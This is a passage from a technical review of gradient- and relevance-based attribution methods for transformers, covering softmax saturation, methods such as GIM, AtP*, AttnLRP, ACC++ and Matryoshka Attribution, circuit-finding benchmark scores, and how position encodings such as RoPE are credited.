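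The remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In the example, blocking the layer that produces the response leaves only the direct effect, which is 1. In a model with 31 layers, this value would raise the average to about 0.04. The new estimate is still too low, but the component moves up the ranking.

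Kramár and colleagues tested whether cancellation explained the neurons that GradDrop recovered. They divided the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect. A high ratio indicates that later layers cancelled much of the direct effect. The median ratio was 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The three worst false negatives had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The first two fit the explanation, but the third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

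GradDrop requires one backward pass per layer, and it helps less when an analyst averages over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to differ from prompt to prompt. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full AtP\* for a single pair of prompts. For many prompts, they recommend only the softmax correction for attention components, and plain attribution patching for neurons. They also provide a test that bounds the size of any effect the ranking has missed.

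### Softening the backward pass

Edin and colleagues propose gradient interaction modifications (GIM), which changes three calculations in the backward pass and leaves the model's forward pass unchanged. Because GIM changes the gradient, its correction also reaches earlier components.

For attention, GIM uses a *temperature*, a number that divides all the scores before the softmax. A temperature above 1 makes the weights more even. GIM runs the model normally, then recomputes the attention weights at a temperature of 2 and uses the new weights to calculate the softmax derivatives.

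In the example with scores of 10, 10 and 0, the softer weights are about 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003. The derivative for each of the first two scores rises from 0.00001 to 0.0017, about 150 times as large. GIM also reduces ordinary saturation. For the two tokens with scores of 5 and 0, the slope rises from 0.0066 to 0.070, and the predicted change from −0.07 to −0.70, compared with a true change of −0.99. (If we keep the factor of ½ that comes from dividing the scores by 2, the prediction is −0.35.)

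Edin and colleagues found this technique by experiment rather than by deriving it from the joint effect. In their comparisons on language models, it approximated the joint effect of suppressing the two largest scores better than the ordinary gradient did. However, softening the weights also gives influence to positions that received little attention from the head. At a very high temperature, all positions would have equal weight, and the softmax derivative would contain no information about where the head attended. Edin and colleagues found that the best temperature varied with the model and dataset, and very high temperatures made the attributions worse.

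GIM's other two alterations deal with different interactions. One concerns layer normalisation, which rescales the sum of many components' outputs to a standard size. Removing one component can therefore make the others larger, which hides part of the effect of the removal. GIM treats the scaling factor as a constant so that this compensation does not reduce the component's attribution.

GIM also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, such as a query and a key. Suppose an input of 3 gives a query of 12 and a key of 15, so their product is 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the product by 180, but gradient × input gives 360 because it counts the product once through the query and again through the key. The estimate for $x^2$ in the first section was twice the true change for the same reason. Halving the gradient corrects this error,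 but it creates one when a component affects only the query. If such a component contributes all 12 of the query, removing it lowers the product by 180. The ordinary gradient gives 180, while GIM gives 90. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the correction is too coarse for such components.

On a benchmark for finding circuits, GIM did better on average than the other methods that Edin and colleagues could run on every task and model, at least on the measure that accounts for the sign of each effect. But they question whether the joint effect is always the right quantity to estimate. It is the right one if an upstream change affects several interacting scores. If the change affects only one, the individual effect is correct, and GIM overestimates it because it assumes that every change affects all the interacting scores. This assumption is hard to check in a deep model because the number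 of paths from an early component to later attention scores grows exponentially with depth.

If GIM ranks a key highly because it belongs to a redundant pair, patching that key alone will have almost no effect, and an analyst checking GIM's results this way will discard the key as a false positive. Confirming the result requires patching both keys together.

### Does saturation matter in practice?

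Researchers disagree about whether this affects ordinary interpretability work. The question came up in an online discussion of attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), a method that *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced. APD splits a network's weights into components that sum to the original weights, with as few components as possible active on any one input. It uses gradient attributions to decide which components are active, so if the attributions miss an active component, that affects what APD learns.

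One participant doubted that gradients were accurate enough for this and asked whether anyone had compared them with removing components. Members of the APD team replied that they had tried removing components one at a time in earlier versions, mostly on a small hand-built model, and had seen little difference. They agreed that plain gradients would probably be inadequate for larger models or other architectures, and planned to use integrated gradients or a learned mask instead.

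Another researcher defended gradients more strongly. In their experience, gradient attributions, especially IG, were almost identical to the effects of removing components, which was why people used edge attribution patching instead of slower methods such as ACDC. They thought the challenge was interpreting the attributions rather than computing them. The critic accepted IG but still worried about saturated softmaxes. The things a network has learned to do reliably are presumably among its most important structures, so it seemed backwards to use a method that ignores them.

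Neither the critic nor the defender of gradients had measured how often this happens in current language models, as the critic acknowledged. The plot the defender cited came from Mamba, which does not use softmax attention, though the defender reported similar results for transformers. APD's tests used toy networks without attention.

In the Pythia study, attribution patching beat the gradient-free alternatives, which agrees with the defenders' experience, but its errors were concentrated in queries and keys, as the critic would expect. Its estimates can look close in a plot across components even when they miss the few that direct attention, particularly if the plot covers only head outputs, for which Nanda also found the estimate close.

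The size of the gradient's error also depends on what the analyst replaces. In attribution patching, if a head attends to the same place in both prompts, there may be no difference in its attention to patch. APD instead estimates the effect of removing a component altogether. Suppose one component supplies all of a head's query weights, and the head's scores are 5 and 0. Removing the component sets both scores to 0, so the weight on the first token falls from 0.993 to 0.5, a change of −0.49. The gradient estimate is −0.03. Saturation can therefore cause larger errors in APD than a comparison between two similar prompts would suggest.

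Someone suggested that saturated softmaxes might explain the disappointing results of an earlier attempt to find more interpretable directions in a language model's activations. One of the researchers involved doubted this because averaging gradients along a path from a baseline had given similar results. The researcher also argued that a saturated softmax really is insensitive to small changes, and can pass no more than one bit between two components that it always connects, though that bit may be important.

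The one-bit limit is reasonable for a single key and a single query, because the head either attends to that key or does not. It is too low for a query that can select any position. A head choosing among 1,024 positions can convey up to 10 bits, even though the gradient is close to zero at each position.

Later versions of parameter decomposition moved away from gradient attribution. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes APD as a first attempt and presents a successor, stochastic parameter decomposition. This change is weak evidence about saturation, because the APD team had also found their method too sensitive to its settings for use on large models. Goodfire cites a more relevant result when introducing a further version for full language models. Decomposition by ablation, which removes components instead of using gradients, identified induction heads in a small transformer.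 These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, so the method recovered a computation that depends on which positions the heads attend to.

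## Methods that hold attention fixed, and how they score against the alternatives

AtP\* and GIM are designed to recover the credit that a gradient loses in a saturated softmax. Several other methods instead treat the attention weights as constants in the backward pass. An attention head then passes credit to the information it copied, but none to the computation that determined where to copy from.

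When the attention weights are held constant, the derivative of a head's output, $o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}v_j$, is $A_{ij}$ with respect to the value $v_j$ and zero with respect to every attention score. Anything earlier in the model that affects the output only through the query-key path therefore receives zero attribution.

### A lookup without the question

In the prompt "The red box holds a coin and the blue box holds a key. The red box holds a", changing the last colour to "blue" changes the answer from "coin" to "key". Suppose one head does the lookup, with scores of 5 for "coin" and 0 for "key" when the last colour is red, and the reverse when it is blue. The value at "coin" adds 1 to the output and the value at "key" subtracts 1. Changing the colour therefore moves the output from 0.99 to −0.99.

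A language model computes each position from that position and earlier ones, so the values at "coin" and "key" are the same in both prompts. The prompts differ only in where the head looks. Four ways of treating the softmax give very different estimates of the effect of the colour:

| Treatment of the softmax | Estimated change in output |
|---|---|
| Attention weights held fixed | 0 |
| Ordinary gradient | −0.13 |
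| Gradient at temperature 2, as in GIM | −1.40 |
| Softmax recomputed exactly, as in AtP\* | −1.97 (correct) |

The ordinary gradient captures only 7% of the effect, but it has the right sign. Holding attention fixed gives an attribution of zero whether attention is soft or sharp, so this false negative doesn't depend on saturation.

### Who holds attention fixed, and why

One reason to hold attention fixed is LRP's rule that total relevance stays constant from layer to layer. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) explains that attention breaks this rule because the attention weights depend on the input. With fixed weights, a head is linear in its values, so the standard LRP rule for linear layers applies. Ali and colleagues used this approach in 2022 for CP-LRP (conservative propagation), which sends all of a head's relevance to the values.

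Relevance patching (RelP) adapts the idea to finding circuits. It computes gradient × input with a modified backward pass that treats the attention weights and the layer normalisation scaling factor as constants. It therefore assigns no attribution to queries and keys, whereas GIM does.

Anthropic's attribution graphs, introduced in 2025, also freeze the attention pattern. They replace a model's MLPs with a trained substitute whose units, called features, are easier to interpret. With attention and normalisation frozen, one feature's influence on another's input is linear for a given prompt, so the graph can show exact contributions within the substitute model. The graph can show that a feature at "coin" contributed to the answer, but not why the head attended to "coin".

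Edin and colleagues object that not propagating through the attention weights discards potentially crucial information. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues proposed in 2024, does propagate through them. It divides a head's relevance equally between the weights and the values, passes the weights' half back through the softmax, and divides the relevance that reaches the attention scores equally between queries and keys.

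You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, give AttnLRP's softmax rule as

$$R_{s_j} = s_j\Big(R_{A_j} - A_j\sum_k R_{A_k}\Big),$$

where $R_{A_j}$ is the relevance that reaches the weight on position $j$, and $R_{s_j}$ is the relevance that its score receives. If $R_{A_j}$ equals the weight times its gradient, the right-hand side becomes the score times the ordinary softmax derivative. AttnLRP therefore restores the query-key path but not the credit that saturation removes from it.

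For example, a head with attention scores of 5 and 0 and values of 1 and 0 outputs 0.993. CP-LRP assigns all of this to the first value. AttnLRP assigns 0.497 to that value and 0.497 to its attention weight, but only 0.017 of the weight's 0.497 passes back through the softmax to the score. The other 0.48 reaches neither the scores nor the values.

The result also depends on the zero point of the scores. Adding 100 to both scores leaves the attention weights unchanged but raises the first score's relevance from 0.017 to 0.35 and lowers the second's from 0 to −0.33.

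Another weakness of the equal division is that its scores depend on the order of multiplication, which violates implementation invariance. You and colleagues demonstrate this with the product $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$. The rule credits 2, 3 and 4 with 6, 6 and 12 if a network multiplies 2 by 3 first, but with 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies 3 by 4 first. Their finite effects are equal, since setting any of them to zero removes the whole 24. The same problem arises in attention without a softmax, where a network can multiply queries, keys and values in either order.

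### Explaining the attention pattern separately

A method can hold attention fixed when it explains the output, then explain the attention pattern in a second step. Anthropic's later work on query-key attributions does this by starting from the score before the softmax. That score is the product of a query and a key, each of which is a sum of contributions from features. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for each pair of features:

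$$s = \Big(\sum_a q_a\Big)\cdot\Big(\sum_b k_b\Big) = \sum_{a,b} q_a \cdot k_b$$

Suppose a query of 3 is the sum of 2 from one feature and 1 from another, and a key of 4 is the sum of 3 from one feature and 1 from another. The score of 12 then divides exactly into products of 6, 2, 3 and 1. Each product belongs to a pair of features, one from the query and one from the key, so it doesn't have to be halved between them. In the box example, the important pair would be a feature for "asking about red" at the end of the prompt and a feature for "item in the red box" at "coin".

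This explains one score, but the softmax makes attention weights depend only on the differences between scores. A pair that adds 10 to every position's score has no effect on the weights, however large its term in the sum is. A position with a high score can also get little attention if another position scores higher.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, account for this competition by applying IG to a single attention weight. Their method, ACC++, divides the vector at a token position into the outputs of earlier components. It then divides each output along the directions that a head's query-key matrix can read. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate *signal*, and it adds a known amount $c_{ij}$ to the score of every position $j$. The attribution of signal $i$ for attending to position $s$ is

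$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \int_0^1 p_s(t)\Big(c_{is} - \sum_j c_{ij}\,p_j(t)\Big)\,dt,$$

where $p(t)$ is the softmax of the scores multiplied by $t$. The path starts with all scores at zero, where attention is uniform, and ends at the actual scores.

Suppose three signals contribute (4, 0), (1, 0) and (3, 3) to the scores of two positions. The scores total 8 and 3, so softmax gives the first position a weight of 0.993. IG attributes 0.395, 0.099 and 0 to the signals, which add up to the rise in the first position's weight from 0.5 to 0.993. The third signal gets nothing because it raises both scores equally. Multiplying the first signal's contribution by the gradient at the actual scores would give it 0.027.

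ACC++ then removes signals in order of attribution until the attention weight falls below a threshold, which depends on how many positions the head can attend to. With 20 positions and the setting used for English name prompts, the threshold is 0.125. Removing signals cumulatively can reveal redundancy, because the method keeps going when the first removal has little effect. However, ACC++ computes the attributions only once, so the set of signals it finds may not be the smallest possible.

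Repeating the procedure for earlier heads produces a circuit for one prompt. On John-and-Mary-style prompts in Gemma-2 2B, the circuits averaged 87 components and 215 connections, compared with 688 and 7,086 for the method's predecessor, which used a linear substitute for the softmax. Franco and colleagues also found that one late head in GPT-2 Small finds the right name in different ways depending on name order. When the right name comes second in the opening clause, the head responds to a signal that an automatic labelling system described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the right name comes first, the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A method that holds attention fixed would show the head copying a name in both cases.

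ACC++ doesn't trace back through MLPs, so if an MLP writes the signal that directs a head, the circuit doesn't show what caused the MLP to write it. The labels are also less reliable in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models tested, where only 31% of signals passed the test for a meaningful label, compared with 63% in GPT-2 Small.

### Evidence for dropping the path

Leaving out the query-key path sometimes improves the attributions. You et al. compared CP-LRP and AttnLRP with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one input feature is removed. On a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, CP-LRP, which holds attention fixed, agreed better with these scores. Holding attention fixed helped most in the middle and late layers, while AttnLRP's rule could be more useful in the early ones.

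They suggest two reasons why propagating through the softmax adds error. A softmax gives every position some weight even when all the scores are zero, so LRP can distribute relevance that doesn't reflect any evidence in the input. The rule also approximates the softmax linearly around the actual scores, and removing a word can move the scores far from those values. But CP-LRP does worse than AttnLRP on tests that insert or delete inputs in order of their attributions, so its advantage depends on the measure.

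*Playing the Network Backward* reports a similar result for ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies images. Its method, which sends relevance only through the value path, scored 0.711 for localisation, a measure of whether the attribution falls on the object. Using the full gradient through the attention block lowered the score to 0.624. This comparison favours the value path, because the other settings had been chosen for the best localisation. Localisation is also an imperfect test of an attribution, because the model may have used parts of the image outside the object.

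Neither task isolates routing. A review containing "excellent" is usually positive wherever the word appears, so the word itself may matter more than which position the model reads. An attribution map can highlight a dog in a photograph without explaining how the model came to attend to it. You et al. also observed flatter attention in several middle and late layers. A head that spreads its attention evenly isn't looking up one position, so treating its weights as constants may lose little.

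A test of routing should keep the content the same and change only which item the model needs. The two box prompts do this. A researcher could add more boxes, shuffle their order and patch the last colour to measure its finite effect. An attribution method would pass if it gave the colour a score close to that effect and ranked the queries that carry the colour above components that only process the objects' names. Queries, keys and values would need separate scores, because a method may give the right head a high score without showing why that head attended to the right box.

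### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The most common comparison of these methods uses the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025. It tests whether a method can find the components behind a behaviour in GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. There are 12 combinations of task and model:

- identifying the right name in John-and-Mary-style sentences, in all four models
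- addition and subtraction, in Llama only
- simple multiple-choice questions, in every model except GPT-2
- school science questions, with an easy set for Gemma and Llama and a hard set for Llama.

Each prompt has a counterpart with a different answer. A method ranks the model's components, and the benchmark keeps the top $k$ while replacing the rest with their activations from the counterpart. It then measures the logit difference $m(k)$, the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the counterpart's answer. The *faithfulness* of the remaining circuit is

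$$f(k) = \frac{m(k) - m(0)}{m(\text{all}) - m(0)}.$$

$f$ is 0 when no components are kept and 1 when all are kept. The benchmark calculates $f$ for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the components. The area under the resulting curve is the circuit performance ratio (CPR), and higher is better.

A circuit that matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of about 1, but the score has no upper limit. Suppose one head adds 3 to the logit difference and another subtracts 2. The full model's logit difference is 1, while a circuit with only the first head has a difference of 3, so its faithfulness is 3. CPR therefore favors methods that find the components supporting an answer and leave out those opposing it, even if the resulting circuit behaves unlike the model.

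Large circuits also dominate the score. Half of the area comes from circuits that keep between 50% and 100% of the components, and less than 1% comes from circuits that keep under 1% of them. Arora and colleagues point out that a random ranking gets about 0.25 because faithfulness rises from 0 to 1 over the last half of the range.

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on the connections between components, using the benchmark's public test set:

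| Method | Average CPR | Names, GPT-2 | Arithmetic, Llama | Multiple choice, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | 0.93 | 1.20 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| EAP with IG, best version | 1.56 | 1.85 | 0.99 | 1.16 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 2.24 | 1.09 | 2.47 |

GIM has a large lead over the best version of IG on one of the benchmark's scores, but the two methods did about equally well on the other, which measures the distance between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's. This second score ignores the sign of each attribution, and Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM's advantage may come from separating helpful components from harmful ones.

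The softened softmax may not be the main reason for the lead either. Edin and colleagues removed GIM's three changes one at a time, though for attributions to input words, which take less compute. On yes-or-no questions in Gemma-2 2B, they measured how much the model's prediction depended on the highest-scoring words. The full method scored 0.59. It scored 0.53 without the softened softmax, 0.37 without the fixed normalisation factor, and 0.09 without halving products.

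### Restoring the path to RelP

Arora and colleagues ran a more direct test of the query-key path. They took RelP, removed its rule of holding attention fixed, and called the result RelP+QK. They also ran AttnLRP, whose other rules are similar to RelP's. These tests ranked whole attention heads and MLP blocks on the benchmark's validation set:

| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Llama | Addition, Llama | Hard science, Llama | Average of all 12 |
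|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| RelP (attention fixed) | 0.25 | 1.11 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| RelP+QK | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| IG, 10 steps | 1.54 | 1.52 | 1.22 | 1.07 | 1.30 |
| GIM | 1.42 | 1.80 | 1.21 | 1.01 | 1.31 |
| AttnLRP | 1.40 | 1.88 | 1.21 | 1.02 | 1.32 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 1.83 | 2.22 | 1.67 | 2.96 | 2.06 |

Restoring the path raised RelP's average score by only 0.13. It raised the score substantially in three of the twelve cases, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in eight. In GPT-2, RelP did no better than a random ranking at finding the components behind the choice of name, while RelP+QK did much better. On the same task in Llama, restoring the path worsened the ranking.

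Double-counting may explain the uneven results. RelP gives the value path full credit, which is consistent as long as the attention weights get none. RelP+QK keeps that full credit and adds the query-key path, so it counts the product of weights and values twice. AttnLRP halves the credit for both factors. It beat RelP on the name task by 0.77 to 1.15 in all four models, but by only 0.07 on the hard science questions.

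This pattern is the best evidence in the benchmark that the query-key path matters for routing. Crediting the path helps consistently on the name task, which requires the model to choose between two names in the text. But crediting the path isn't enough, because gradient × input includes it too and still scored 0.25 on the name task in GPT-2.

GIM and AttnLRP have almost the same average, so softening the softmax brought no visible benefit here. AtP\* also brought no visible benefit, scoring within 0.03 of plain attribution patching in all eight cases where Arora and colleagues report both. Its softmax correction applies to individual queries and keys, so ranking whole heads may hide any improvement.

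The benchmark is also hard to use as a test of routing. When Arora and colleagues compared rankings, the weaker gradient methods differed from their own method on MLP blocks, but not on attention heads. Some of those MLPs may supply information to queries and keys, but the difference in scores doesn't show that they do.

Arora and colleagues also ranked components by exact patching, one component at a time. The twelve scores average 1.15, lower than the averages for AttnLRP and IG. The benchmark replaces many components together, so it scores methods on how well they predict joint effects. A method could therefore estimate the effects of single-component patching perfectly and still score lower than a method that estimates them less accurately.

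### Learning which components to keep

Matryoshka Attribution, which Arora and colleagues introduced in September 2026, trains its ranking on almost the same quantity that the benchmark measures. Every component starts with a score of zero. At each training step, the method picks a random number $k$ of components to keep and turns the scores into a soft mask whose values add up to $k$. A mask value of 0.7 mixes 70% of a component's normal output with 30% of its output on the counterpart prompt. The method then adjusts the scores by gradient descent to preserve the original answer. Because $k$ varies, one ranking has to work for circuits of every size, with smaller circuits nested inside larger ones.

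The method still uses gradients, but takes them while many components are partly replaced, which can move a softmax out of saturation. For example, if a head has scores of 5 and 0 and both are multiplied by a mask value $m$, the derivative of the first attention weight with respect to $m$ is 0.03 at $m = 1$, where ordinary attribution measures it. The derivative is 0.35 at $m = 0.5$ and 1.25 at $m = 0$. Its average over all values from 0 to 1 is 0.49, which equals the drop in the weight when the mask removes the scores.

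IG takes a similar average, and Arora and colleagues prove that the first step of their method gives, on average, a version of IG that puts most weight on the middle of the path. They also ran the method without updating the mask, to measure what further training adds. That version averaged 1.33, about the same as IG, while the full method reached 2.06. Most of the improvement over IG therefore comes from repeatedly testing components alongside others that the method has already learned to keep or replace.

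On the benchmark's official leaderboard, which uses a secret test set, the version that ranks connections scored 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. It led on every combination of model and task, with improvements between 46% and 343%.

A CPR of 5.6 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits favoured the original answer several times more strongly than the full model did. Arora and colleagues recognise this problem and propose a second measure, *compactness*, which counts how often a circuit still prefers the right answer and gives small circuits more weight. On the validation set, the default version of Matryoshka Attribution averaged 0.83 for connections, compared with 0.93 for IG. A variant that trains more often on small circuits does about as well as IG. For whole components, the two methods were nearly equal, at 0.48 and 0.47. Matryoshka Attribution is much better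 at finding components that push towards an answer, but it is much less clear that it is better at finding a small set that is sufficient for the answer.

Parameter decomposition also moved from gradient attributions to learned masks. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), the successor to APD, in 2025. SPD trains a small function to predict how far each part of a network's weights can be removed without changing the output, giving each part a *causal importance* between 0 and 1. During training, SPD scales each part by a random amount between its importance and 1 and penalises any resulting change in the network's output. A part with an importance of 1 therefore stays intact, while a part with an importance of 0 must be removable, fully or partly, without changing the output.

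SPD therefore doesn't rely on a gradient at the intact network, which was APD's weakness with saturated heads. It also learns how many parts should be active on each input, whereas users of APD had to choose that number. SPD tests its predictions of importance by changing the weights. If it assigns too little importance to the weights that direct a head, some of the random masks will shift the head's attention, and the resulting change in output will count against the prediction.

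## Position encodings and answers that depend on where a token stands

"The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so a model can tell them apart only by word order. An attribution map that scores the words gives no score to their order. The map leaves out the path through which order affects the output, so the fixes for flat regions and saturated softmaxes don't help.

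### How a transformer represents order

Attention has almost no built-in information about order, because shuffling the positions would leave a head's weighted average unchanged. Language models get a little from letting each position attend only to itself and earlier ones, but transformers still need a *position encoding*.

The older kind of position encoding adds a vector $P_i$ for position $i$ to the token's vector $E_i$, so the first layer receives $z_i = E_i + P_i$. The model either learns the position vectors or uses fixed sines and cosines.

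Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes as the most common choice for standard attention. RoPE acts inside every attention layer. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query of $d$ numbers, pair $m$ turns by

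$$\omega_m = 10000^{-2(m-1)/d}$$

radians per token in the original version. The first pair turns by one radian, or 57 degrees. With $d = 128$, the last pair needs about 54,000 tokens for a full turn.

The query and the key both rotate, so only the difference between their angles affects the attention score. *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) explains that position therefore enters attention only as relative distance. If the unrotated arrows both have length 1 and point the same way, the pair adds $\cos(\omega_m(i - j))$ to the score between positions $i$ and $j$.

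A third method, ALiBi, leaves queries and keys alone and subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance.

### A constant instead of an input

When position vectors are added to token embeddings, the output has the same derivative with respect to the position vector $P_i$ as to the token embedding $E_i$, because both affect it only through their sum $z_i$. Suppose one coordinate of $z_i$ is 1, with 0.2 from the token and 0.8 from the position, and the output's slope with respect to that coordinate is 3. Gradient × input gives the token a score of 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. The position's score would be 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, but most software never computes it because it doesn't treat position as an input.

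RoPE encodes position by applying a fixed rotation matrix between the token and the attention score. The backward pass goes through this matrix as it would through any weight. Position therefore affects the tokens' attribution scores, but it gets no score of its own because there is no position vector to multiply by the gradient.

### The slope of a rotation

An analyst could treat position as a continuous number and differentiate with respect to it. For the fastest RoPE pair, the result is a poor guide to what happens when a token moves by one place:

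| Distance between query and key | Slope of the cosine | Change when the distance grows by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.46 |
| 1 | −0.84 | −0.96 |
| 3 | −0.14 | +0.34 |

At distance 0 the slope misses the change completely, and at distance 3 it has the wrong sign. The function is smooth, but tokens move in whole steps, and one step is a large part of a turn. The slope works well for slow pairs. For a pair that turns by 0.01 radians per token, the slope and the actual change at distance 100 are both −0.0084.

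So the quality of the estimate depends on which pairs a head relies on. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) scores how strongly each head in Gemma-2 2B responds to position and to the tokens themselves at each RoPE frequency. These scores could help an analyst judge where to trust a positional slope.

Gradient × input would multiply the slope by the position number, which also makes the score depend on where the numbering starts. Shifting a whole text by 100 places leaves the distances between tokens unchanged, so a RoPE model gives the same output. But a token at position 2 moves to position 102, and its score becomes 51 times as large. It is safer to assign the token a different whole-number position, rerun the model and record the change in output.

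### Giving position a share of the relevance

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, propose to put position on the list of inputs. They treat each input as a pair, made up of a token vector and its positional information in each of the model's $K$ layers:

$$\big(E_i, (P_{i,1}, \dots, P_{i,K})\big)$$

For added encodings, which act only at the input, they divide the relevance of the sum in proportion to its two parts:

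$$R(P_i) = P_i\,\frac{R(z_i)}{P_i + E_i + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. In the example above, a relevance of 3 splits into 2.4 for the position and 0.6 for the token.

For RoPE, they extend AttnLRP's equal division of products to the rotation. The rotation at position $i$ in layer $k$ gets half the relevance that reaches the rotated query and half of what reaches the rotated key:

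$$R(P_{i,k}) = \tfrac{1}{2}R(\tilde{Q}_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}R(\tilde{K}_i)$$

The rule gives position that half regardless of what the rotation does. It does so even when a token attends to itself, where the rotations of the query and key cancel and the attention score is the same as it would be without RoPE.

The rule also inherits AttnLRP's problem with saturation. In the earlier example of a head with scores of 5 and 0, the attention scores received only 0.017 of the 0.993 output. Position would get half of that, about 0.008, even if the head attended to the first token purely because of position. The method would also assign almost no relevance to position in a head that always attends to the previous token with near certainty, although such a head is about the clearest case of positional computation.

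### The conservation argument

Bakish and colleagues argue that ignoring position breaks LRP's principle that total relevance stays constant. This is correct for added encodings, because the relevance at the first layer belongs to $E_i + P_i$, and reporting only the token's share leaves out the position's. In three sizes of DeiT, an image transformer, position accounted for 9%, 17% and 22% of the total relevance.

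The argument doesn't apply to RoPE, where position is not a separate term in a sum. The paper's proof that its rotary rule conserves relevance assumes that the tokens' scores already add up to the output. It then adds the position scores, so the total equals the output only if the position scores sum to zero.

One constructed example of a failure uses ALiBi. A single attention head reads two tokens, its query, key and value weights are all zero, and each value is a constant $b$. Because the example omits the softmax, the output depends only on distance, and existing LRP rules give both tokens a score of zero. With a softmax, the attention weights would sum to one and the output would be $b$ at any distance, so position would have no effect to explain. A head that copies the previous token is a better example. Swapping two earlier tokens changes its output, but existing rules attribute that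 output to the copied token, not to its position.

Their ALiBi rule also depends on where a text starts. It divides the relevance of the distance $i - j$ between $i$ and $j$ in proportion to their size. Positions 2 and 1 get 2 and −1 times the relevance, while positions 102 and 101 get 102 and −101 times, although the distance is 1 in both cases. (The printed formula omits the minus sign, and without it the shares don't add up.)

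### What the masking tests measured

To compare attributions, Bakish and colleagues masked tokens in order of their scores and tracked the output. One measure is the area under the curve of the output, where higher is better. The other is the area under the curve of the squared error, where lower is better. In one of two versions of the test on LLaMA-3 8B, the results were:

| Method | Multiple choice: output area | Multiple choice: error area | Wikipedia text: output area | Wikipedia text: error area |
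|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.365 | 66.4 | 0.559 | 41.7 |
| Position relevance only | 0.374 | 61.0 | 0.557 | 40.5 |
| Both combined | 0.377 | 61.3 | 0.562 | 40.5 |

The combined method cut the error area by 7.7% on multiple-choice questions but by only 3% on ordinary text. Bakish and colleagues suggest that shifts in relevance matter less in long texts. The way models answer multiple-choice questions may also contribute to this difference. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) discusses a proposal that a model first finds the right answer's place in the list of options, then looks up the letter at that place.

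Surprisingly, position relevance alone did as well as position and token relevance combined. In a RoPE model, this "position" score consists entirely of relevance taken from queries and keys, which also carry information about the tokens. The result may therefore show that crediting the query-key path in every layer helps, whether or not position is the reason.

The method sums only positive contributions, over all layers and all coordinates. If a position contributes 0.8 to a coordinate and the token contributes −0.7, a relevance of 1 splits into 8 and −7, and the final sum includes only the 8. The reported scores therefore don't conserve relevance even where the underlying rules do. Bakish and colleagues tested the method without this separate positive-only sum for each layer, on a LLaMA-2 7B model trained to classify film reviews. The full method had beaten AttnLRP on all four measures,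 but this version did worse than AttnLRP on three of them.

The paper also overstates one result. It reports that its method reduced the error area by 51% for the small model TinyLLaMA, but that figure is for position relevance alone. The combined method reduced it by 39%, and it did slightly worse than AttnLRP in the other version of the test.

The tests mask tokens but never move them, so they only check whether the method found the tokens that matter. One could test the position scores by swapping two tokens or changing the distance between them, then comparing the scores with the change in output.

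### Attributions with a preference for certain places

When an attribution map varies across positions, the variation may come from the attribution method. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained classifiers on sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so no token or position carried information about the answer. They fine-tuned BERT, which has learned position vectors, and ModernBERT, which uses RoPE, ten times each, and recorded which token each of six attribution methods ranked first.

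Without bias, each position should get the highest score equally often. On ModernBERT, the plain gradient gave the top score to the first token far too often. The top scores from integrated gradients (IG) were spread more evenly over the positions, but fell on full stops more often than on commas. These patterns may partly reflect the trained model, since a classifier can respond to position even when position is useless. But the methods disagreed on the same model, so the model can't be the only cause. RoPE didn't remove the problem. An analyst who sees a high score on the first token should check whether the method also puts one there on random data.

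### Finding the example that settles the answer

Some answers depend on which earlier item the model looks up. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attributions can identify that item. Each prompt gave ten examples of a rule and then a question. Nine examples fitted two rules, and the other, decisive example ruled one of them out. In a task about position, "a a b a" gives "b", which is both the third letter and the odd one out. The decisive example might be "k i k k" giving "k", which shows that the rule is to take the third letter.

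They used five tasks of this kind and a sixth in which the model only had to recall the number paired with a given key. They fine-tuned six language models with 2 to 27 billion weights on the tasks and kept only the questions the models answered correctly. An attribution method succeeded if it ranked the decisive example first (10% by chance) or in the top two (20% by chance).

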